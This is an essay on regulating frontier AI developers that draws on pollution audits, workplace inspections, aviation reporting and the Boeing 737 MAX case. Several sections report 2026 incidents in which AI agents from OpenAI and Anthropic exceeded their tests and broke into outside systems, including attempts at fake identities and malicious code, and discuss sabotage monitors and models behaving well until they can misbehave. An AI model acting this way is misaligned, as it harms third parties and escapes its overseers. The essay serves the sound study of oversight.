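A planning regulator could manage with fewer people, because reading a few plans a year takes much less work than testing every model. But without testers, it could not tell whether the results in those plans were true.

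### When auditors stop depending on their clients

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from a trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, its more polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for false reporting, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

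But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the trial's comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

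- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

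Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing better auditors.

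J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the plants then cut their emissions by 28%, with most of the fall at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator kept for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. The new rules made the regulator more likely to learn which plants deserved a penalty, without raising the penalties themselves.

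Gujarat adopted the approach statewide in 2015, with random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how well any one of them would work alone. The researchers think the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The package also didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of their readings for smoke particles just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

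AI regulators would find parts of the Gujarat audit trial hard to copy. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and a second team can rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model. But an auditor's judgment of whether a company's board takes safety seriously can't be checked by repeating a measurement. Assigning auditors at random also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of those also do other work for the developers.

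### Which AI rules have these features

The table compares the Gujarat trial with several laws and proposals for AI.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Random draw | Central fund, at a flat rate | Surprise repeats of a fifth of readings |
| California's 2026 laws | Company | Company | Register of auditors; records kept for ten years |
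| EU Code of Practice | Company | Company | European Commission can run its own tests |
| OpenAI's proposal | Company | Company | CAISI would certify assessors and test models itself |
| Anthropic's framework | Company, with random assignment suggested for high-stakes cases | Company | Agencies could rate evaluators |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Company chooses one; in the final phase, government assigns another | Companies, through a fund run by the regulator | A second examination of the same company |

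The blueprint is the most similar to the trial, because it separates the auditor's income from the company and has two examiners look at the same thing. California relies on registering auditors and removing dishonest ones from the register, much as Gujarat did before the trial. California's rules on financial interests are useful, but an auditor who owns no shares in a company may still want to be hired again next year.

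The White House Accord also leaves the companies to hire their own auditors. None of the arrangements for AI links an auditor's pay to accuracy.

Repeat measurements are probably the easiest feature to add. A regulator could let companies keep their own auditors and have its staff rerun a random sample of the tests. If a company reported ten test results, two of them false, and the regulator repeated two of the ten, the chance of catching at least one false result would be

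1 − (8/10 × 7/9) = 38%

If the company did the same thing every year, the regulator would have a 76% chance of catching it within three years. That is above the two-thirds chance at which a fine of 3% of turnover was large enough in the earlier example. But three years is a long time in AI, and the regulator would still have to win its case.

### Audits and plans that only test the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, raised a deeper objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other public services. Power argued that auditors who cannot inspect the work itself instead inspect the system meant to control it, checking whether a procedure exists and whether somebody signed the form. Organisations learn to produce the records auditors want, and can become much easier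 to audit without doing their work any better.

Power's objection applies to audits of safety frameworks. An auditor can confirm that an executive read the test results before a release, but would find it much harder to establish whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous capability, or whether the executive would ever have said no. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or whether any omissions were justified.

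Auditors tend to rely on paperwork partly because checking documents costs less than taking measurements. Gujarat's old system was an extreme case, since the going price for an audit did not even cover the cost of measuring. Where something can be measured, the trial suggests paying for the measurement and having someone repeat it. Power's objection remains strong for audits of governance, which produce no reading to repeat. The higher assurance levels in Brundage and colleagues' proposal would help somewhat, because auditors would watch the company make decisions.

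This weakness is worse in safety plans. An auditor chooses which documents to request, but a company decides which risks its plan covers, how it describes them and which test results to include. If the plan omits a danger, someone who reads only the plan cannot tell whether the company overlooked it or left it out because the remedy is expensive.

Companies may also help design the measures a regulator uses to assess them. OpenAI's proposal asks CAISI to measure how much AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, using methods developed with the companies and data the companies supply. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever designs such a measure decides what counts as dangerous. A planning regulator that based its forecasts on companies' figures would face the same problem. It could use the companies' expertise but publish the methods, have outsiders test them and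 keep the final decision for itself.

Plans cover future work that an audit of present conduct would miss, and a regulator can later compare the plans with what happened. If a company predicted in January that no model would reach a certain level before December, and one did so in April, the regulator has reason to trust the company's next forecast less.

The regulator could also repeat some of the tests in a plan. In the invented three-year plan described earlier, the developer lifted a restriction because its monitoring system had caught 96 of 100 planted acts of sabotage. A government team could plant 100 acts of its own. If the system caught only 70, the developer's testers probably made theirs too easy to find.

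### Two break-ins by AI agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems during tests. These cases show how quickly different kinds of oversight might have revealed such a problem.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

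On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems at least three months after they happened.

An annual audit would have been a slow way to discover either break-in. If the weakness in Anthropic's tests lasted from April to the end of July, an audit on a random date had at most a one-in-three chance of falling in that period. An earlier audit could have done more good by finding the weakness before any agent used it, but only if the auditor had examined the company's private test systems and tried to get out of them. An auditor who examined only released models would have missed both problems.

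Plan reviewers could not have detected the break-ins either, because they review plans once a year and rely on what the company already knows. But they could have asked how each company kept its agents isolated during tests and how it would find out if the isolation failed. If a company had no good answer, the reviewers would have seen the gap in its plan months before the first incident.

A legal duty to report incidents helps only once the company knows that something has happened. California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report, so in the Hugging Face case the deadline would have been 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. The duty is more useful for warning everyone else. As soon as one developer reported that its agents had left a test environment, a regulator could have asked every other developer to search its records for the same thing. Such a request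 might have shortened the ten days between OpenAI tracing the first attack to its own agents and Anthropic's disclosure.

It is also unclear which incidents a developer has to report. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the problem with a 2022 American law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed the law, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. The new federal task force on AI is due to review how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

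In the Hugging Face case, the fastest way to detect the attack would have been to automatically monitor every connection that agents made from a test system to the outside world, with alerts sent to someone outside the team running the test. A standing supervisory team could check that this monitoring was in place and see the alerts. Victims also need an easy way to tell the regulator what they have seen, because the victim in this case knew about the attack before the developer did.

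### What companies will tell an adviser

Some information doesn't show up in measurements, such as an engineer's suspicion that a test is too easy or a manager's doubt that a safeguard will be ready on time. Supporters of the planning model expect companies to share these doubts more readily with an adviser than with an official who can fine them.

The best-known evidence comes from American aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

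The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has since received more than two million reports, which have helped officials and airlines correct confusing charts, procedures and equipment.

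This history supports separating the adviser from the enforcer, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The pilots gained confidentiality and protection from penalties together, so we can't tell which mattered more. NASA also warns against using the reports to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

The programme would be difficult to adapt to AI companies. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly in the United States, so a report without a name is hard to trace. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so an official who read about an unusual training method could probably guess which one used it. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report hazards, since the next accident could kill them. A company that admits to a weak safeguard may lose customers or face a lawsuit, even if the regulator promises not to fine it.

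The closest equivalent to confidential reporting by pilots would be a similar channel for individual employees of AI companies. An engineer who reported a faulty test would be in much the same position as a pilot, with a career to protect and direct knowledge of what went wrong. The body that ran the channel could combine reports from several companies before sharing them, which would make each report harder to trace.

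Britain's AI Security Institute provides some evidence that companies will also give access to a public body that cannot punish them. It has no regulatory powers, yet developers show it unreleased models and publish some of the faults it finds. CAISI has no power to punish them either, and appears to have achieved less with a much smaller budget. Companies may share more with an adviser whose staff are good enough to help them. But they can withdraw that access whenever they like, and a company with something to hide is the most likely to do so.

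In Gujarat, outsiders measured the plants' smoke themselves, so they didn't need the plants to be candid. An AI regulator can similarly demand test results and activity records under threat of penalty, and repeat a sample of the tests. It can't use this method to find out what doubts a company has about its own safeguards.

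## Whether companies act on plans and audits when it costs them

Even when a company knows how to fix a weak safeguard that a regulator has found, it still has to pay for the repair. Studies of polluting plants and dangerous workplaces show what has led other firms to pay. AI developers have a shorter record. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a safety promise that could have been very expensive to keep, but that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work for weeks.

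### Planning duties and toxic chemicals

Several American states, including Massachusetts, require factories to plan how they will use or release fewer toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested whether this changes what factories do by comparing those that had to plan with those that did not. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of chemical releases. The comparison was needed because reported releases fell by more than 45% nationwide between 1988 and 1994, so a fall in one state would not by itself show that its law had worked.

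Plants required to plan cut their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change production so that it created less waste. This is encouraging for the planning model, because a law like the one in Massachusetts lets a company ignore its plan.

A later study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, used differences in the timing and content of states' programmes and also found strong evidence that they can affect releases. But plants report their own releases to the federal register. According to a working-paper version, closer monitoring could push the reported figures either up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that had been under-reporting might have to report more pollution without emitting any more, so some of the measured change may be a change in reporting. States also chose whether to pass these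 laws, and those that did may have differed in other ways, such as how much local people cared about pollution.

Many of these changes probably saved companies at least as much as they cost. Companies also tend to make the cheapest changes first, so later plans may achieve less than early ones. A duty to plan might get AI developers to do useful work they had neglected, but the pollution studies give no evidence that it would get them to delay a valuable model.

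### Random inspections in California

Regulators usually inspect places they already suspect, such as workplaces with bad records, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces can make inspections look useless or even harmful. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that the standard statistical corrections can still give very inaccurate results.

California's workplace-safety agency chooses some sites at random, which avoids the problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 sites picked at random with 409 similar sites that the agency could have picked but did not. Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. These figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less,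 so the inspections may have reduced serious injuries more than minor ones.

The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' chances of survival. This supports inspections, since opponents of regulation often predict such losses, but it also means the repairs were probably cheap. The study shows that a visit from an inspector who can impose penalties can get firms to make affordable improvements. It doesn't test what firms do when safety is expensive.

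In *The evidence is in*, Brad Hammock, a lawyer for employers, said that enforcement is supposed to reduce injuries and that it would have been bigger news if it had not. A trial in India came close to finding that enforcement did not work.

### Extra inspections in India

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random.

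Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that a plant's chances of being inspected and of being cited for breaking pollution standards both more than doubled. Yet the plants complied only slightly more.

The researchers blame poor targeting. This regulator reserved expensive penalties mainly for extreme polluters, and the random visits found no more of those than usual. A citation cost most plants little, so although the chance of detection had doubled, the penalty was still too small to deter them. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group.

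When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the experimental result. The officials knew little about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers think better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

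The Californian and Indian results can both be right. In California, researchers compared an inspection with no inspection, and many repairs were probably cheap. In India, the regulator was already visiting the worst plants, so the extra visits went mostly to plants that faced little risk of a penalty. An additional inspection is most useful at a company that has a serious problem and expects to be penalized for it.

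A regulator with a dozen AI developers can visit all of them, but it has to decide what to examine at each one. Discretion could help with that decision. For example, the regulator could spend most of its time on systems where AI agents run with few restrictions, and only a little on a chatbot that has barely changed since the last visit.

Officials who choose everything themselves will only look where they already expect trouble, so a few random checks are still worthwhile. If the Indian ratio held for every visit, 100 targeted inspections would achieve as much as 300 random ones. Replacing 20 of the targeted inspections with random ones would reduce the total from 300 units to

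80 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 260

The regulator would give up 13% of the immediate benefit, but it would learn whether its suspicions were accurate, and no company could be sure which systems would escape attention.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it would have to pause.

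The promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards.

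The pledge influenced Anthropic's behavior while compliance was affordable. The company says the pledge led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stronger set of protections in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable.

The next set would have cost much more. For the most capable models, it might have included security that could stop the world's best-equipped spies. The research organisation RAND considered such security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies, so keeping the pledge could have meant a very long pause.

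In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The new policy says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

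Anthropic had also expected its triggers to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it had trouble telling when a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended.

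GovAI also notes that if a company must pause when it declares a model dangerous, it has a reason not to declare it. Coglianese and Lazer showed that planning duties can have the same weakness.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, and Anthropic couldn't yet match them. The company admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. A regulator that had examined all the developers could tell it. The cooperation game similarly works only if each side can see what the other did.

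Two GovAI researchers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first reacted badly to the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to the public, whereas a report in which the company admits to a high risk and justifies the release would attract less attention. They worried that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the promise was firmer than it was.

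Williams and Freund later became more positive. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a highly capable model. They also argued that a company that blames competition should press harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic did so three months later, when it proposed mandatory testing.

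Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it already had. Still, the episode weakens the case for planning without enforcement, because the company kept its promise while the burden was moderate but rewrote it before the burden became extreme. By the end of May it had issued three more versions of the policy. A law could have prevented the company from retreating on its own, but only if it had also addressed the complaint that rivals faced no such duty.

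### The pauses of summer 2026

Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some work anyway. OpenAI says that immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to restart.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. This training was meant to prepare models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in September that it had held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place.

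OpenAI had a separate reason to slow work on Astra, its next major model. Tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, which required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

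Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, after reporting that its models had got into real computer systems during tests. Reuters reported that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own testing. Nolan (2026) adds that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes a narrower pause, covering some training.

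These pauses were expensive for a voluntary safety measure. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figures. The pauses were also limited, as OpenAI's smaller training runs and customer product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks is about an eighth of the 110 days that typically separate major models. A company that accepts such a delay might still refuse to wait a year for a secure data centre.

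This helps explain why Anthropic could dismiss the idea of a pause in February but then pause in the summer. The summer pause was short and was meant to repair a specific fault. Anthropic's main rival had also stopped some work, so Anthropic fell less far behind.

### Why the companies stopped

The same pause could come from goodwill, fear of regulation or embarrassment over a public incident. OpenAI's framework suggests it could also come from an earlier promise. We would expect to see slightly different things in each case.

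| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill | The company acts on dangers that outsiders do not know about | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work from early April |
| An earlier promise | The company acts when its own rules require it, even without an incident | OpenAI slowed Astra |
| Fear of regulation | The company acts when new rules or penalties seem likely | EU enforcement powers began in August; members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July |
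| A public incident | The company acts soon after exposure and relaxes when attention fades | Both companies paused work after the break-ins |

The April transfer is the best evidence that Anthropic was motivated by something other than publicity. It came months before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, and according to Gizmodo, the company said the effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. But Anthropic had just developed a model that was very good at hacking and had valuable secrets to protect, so a company acting only in its own interest might have done the same.

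The Astra decision suggests that a written promise can work without a law. But OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. It also made the decision less than a month after Hugging Face announced the attack, when a dangerous release would have looked especially reckless.

The timing of the other pauses suggests that the incidents prompted them. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that the Hugging Face attack changed how AI companies thought about safety and that researchers inside them were truly worried. If so, an incident can create goodwill as well as embarrassment. Politicians were reacting to the same events, so it is hard to separate fear of regulation from either motive.

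The better evidence is mostly inside the companies. Dated messages and minutes would show whether managers decided to stop before or after a journalist, a victim or an official contacted them, and what reasons they gave each other. A regulator could also ask for a list of every serious fault found in testing over the past year, including those that never became public. If a company stopped work only over the faults that became public, it was probably protecting its reputation.

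Outsiders could judge why companies made these changes partly by how long the changes last. If OpenAI still isolates its agents more strictly a year later, even though this slows research and nobody is writing about Hugging Face anymore, publicity is a poor explanation for the change. Outsiders could also check whether developers with no public incident of their own tightened their controls in the same weeks. If so, those developers were either learning from their rivals or worried about new laws.

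The right approach for a regulator depends on why a company acts on plans and audits. If the company responds to publicity, the regulator should impose a strong duty to report incidents, because the company won't act on faults that stay secret. If it fears regulation, the regulator needs credible penalties. If it acts from goodwill, technical help may be enough, at least until competition gets fiercer.

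Anthropic also says its audits before release gave no warning that the models would misbehave as seriously as they did in these incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules, to see whether it breaks them. An outside auditor who repeated only the earlier tests would probably have approved the same models.

### Boeing and its regulator

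Even an expert regulator with strong legal powers may fail to use them. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe. Two of the airliners then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Congress had required the FAA to let manufacturers do part of the certification work. Some Boeing employees therefore examined their own company's aircraft for the government while Boeing paid them. After an 18-month investigation, a House committee reported that some of these employees had failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

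The FAA's own specialists objected to some of Boeing's choices, but their managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing". In a survey, FAA employees said they believed their managers cared more about helping the aviation industry reach its goals. Competition with Airbus put Boeing under pressure to cut costs and keep the aircraft on schedule.

Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral. It blames Boeing's engineering and secrecy as well as the regulator. Fortune (2020) lists five main causes, two of which concern Boeing's relationship with the FAA: the conflict of interest in delegating the work, and Boeing's influence over senior FAA officials.

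Good Morning America reported that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe". An unsafe product can likewise pass an audit if the standard is weak or if nobody with authority wants to hear that the standard is weak. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures and doesn't assess whether they make the company's models safe.

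### How advisers and auditors lose their independence

The Boeing case includes both kinds of capture. The employees who checked Boeing's aircraft depended on the company for their salaries, much as Gujarat's auditors had on the plants for their fees. Boeing didn't pay the senior FAA officials, but they had apparently come to treat the industry's success as part of their own job. This second kind of capture is the greater danger for a regulator whose main work is helping companies.

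Paying auditors from a central fund would address the first problem but not the second. Separating advice from enforcement would help with the second, but Boeing could still have lobbied the enforcers' managers. The FAA had specialists who saw problems, so better training or access alone would not have been enough without a way to stop managers from quietly ignoring those specialists.

An AI regulator could require any manager who overrules a technical examiner to write down the reason and send it to someone outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee. This would make the decision easier to find before an accident, though it would not stop a manager determined to please a company. The rule works equally well whether the manager rejects an auditor's finding or excuses a late safety plan.

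Anthropic's policy says its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. The rule is sensible, but few reviewers with the right skills are likely to meet it because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

Planning officials would have fewer financial ties but closer working relationships. They might talk to the same safety team every week and share its frustration with managers who delay its projects. That could make them useful allies of the team, but also slow to say in public that its work had failed.

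### Learning from disasters that have not happened

The studies of injuries and pollution had plenty of events to measure. Hundreds of workplaces have enough accidents in a few years for researchers to detect a 9% fall, and inspectors can sample a factory's smoke on any working day. An AI regulator is meant to stop a disaster from ever happening, so it may never have the data to tell whether it is preventing one.

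Suppose each of twelve developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and good regulation would halve that. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then

without good regulation: 0.99¹²⁰ = 30%

with good regulation: 0.995¹²⁰ = 55%

With these invented risks, ten quiet years would be less than twice as likely under good regulation as under useless regulation, so they would be weak evidence of which one a country had. The technology would also have changed many times by then.

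Regulators in other industries can learn from their mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, governments grounded the aircraft, investigators found the faults and engineers repaired them. A similar response might be possible after some AI disasters, but not after an irreversible one. An AI regulator therefore has more reason to act before the evidence is complete, and will more often impose costs on companies to prevent a danger that turns out not to exist.

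The Indian officials could target their visits because some plants were visibly worse than others. An AI company's past record is a weaker guide to whether it needs a visit. A developer may have had no serious accident because its safeguards are good, or because none of its models has been capable of causing one.

The best substitute is to count smaller failures. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to put malicious code into a public software project. A regulator could track how many such actions occur per thousand tests, how long a company takes to notice them and whether the rate falls after a fix. With enough tests, it could try different kinds of oversight on different systems and compare the results, as Duflo and colleagues did with factories.

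A company that searches its records thoroughly will report more failures than one that doesn't look, so a regulator that fined companies for high counts would encourage them to stop looking. No one knows how closely these small failures are related to catastrophic ones. A developer could prevent every escape from its test systems and still train a model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.
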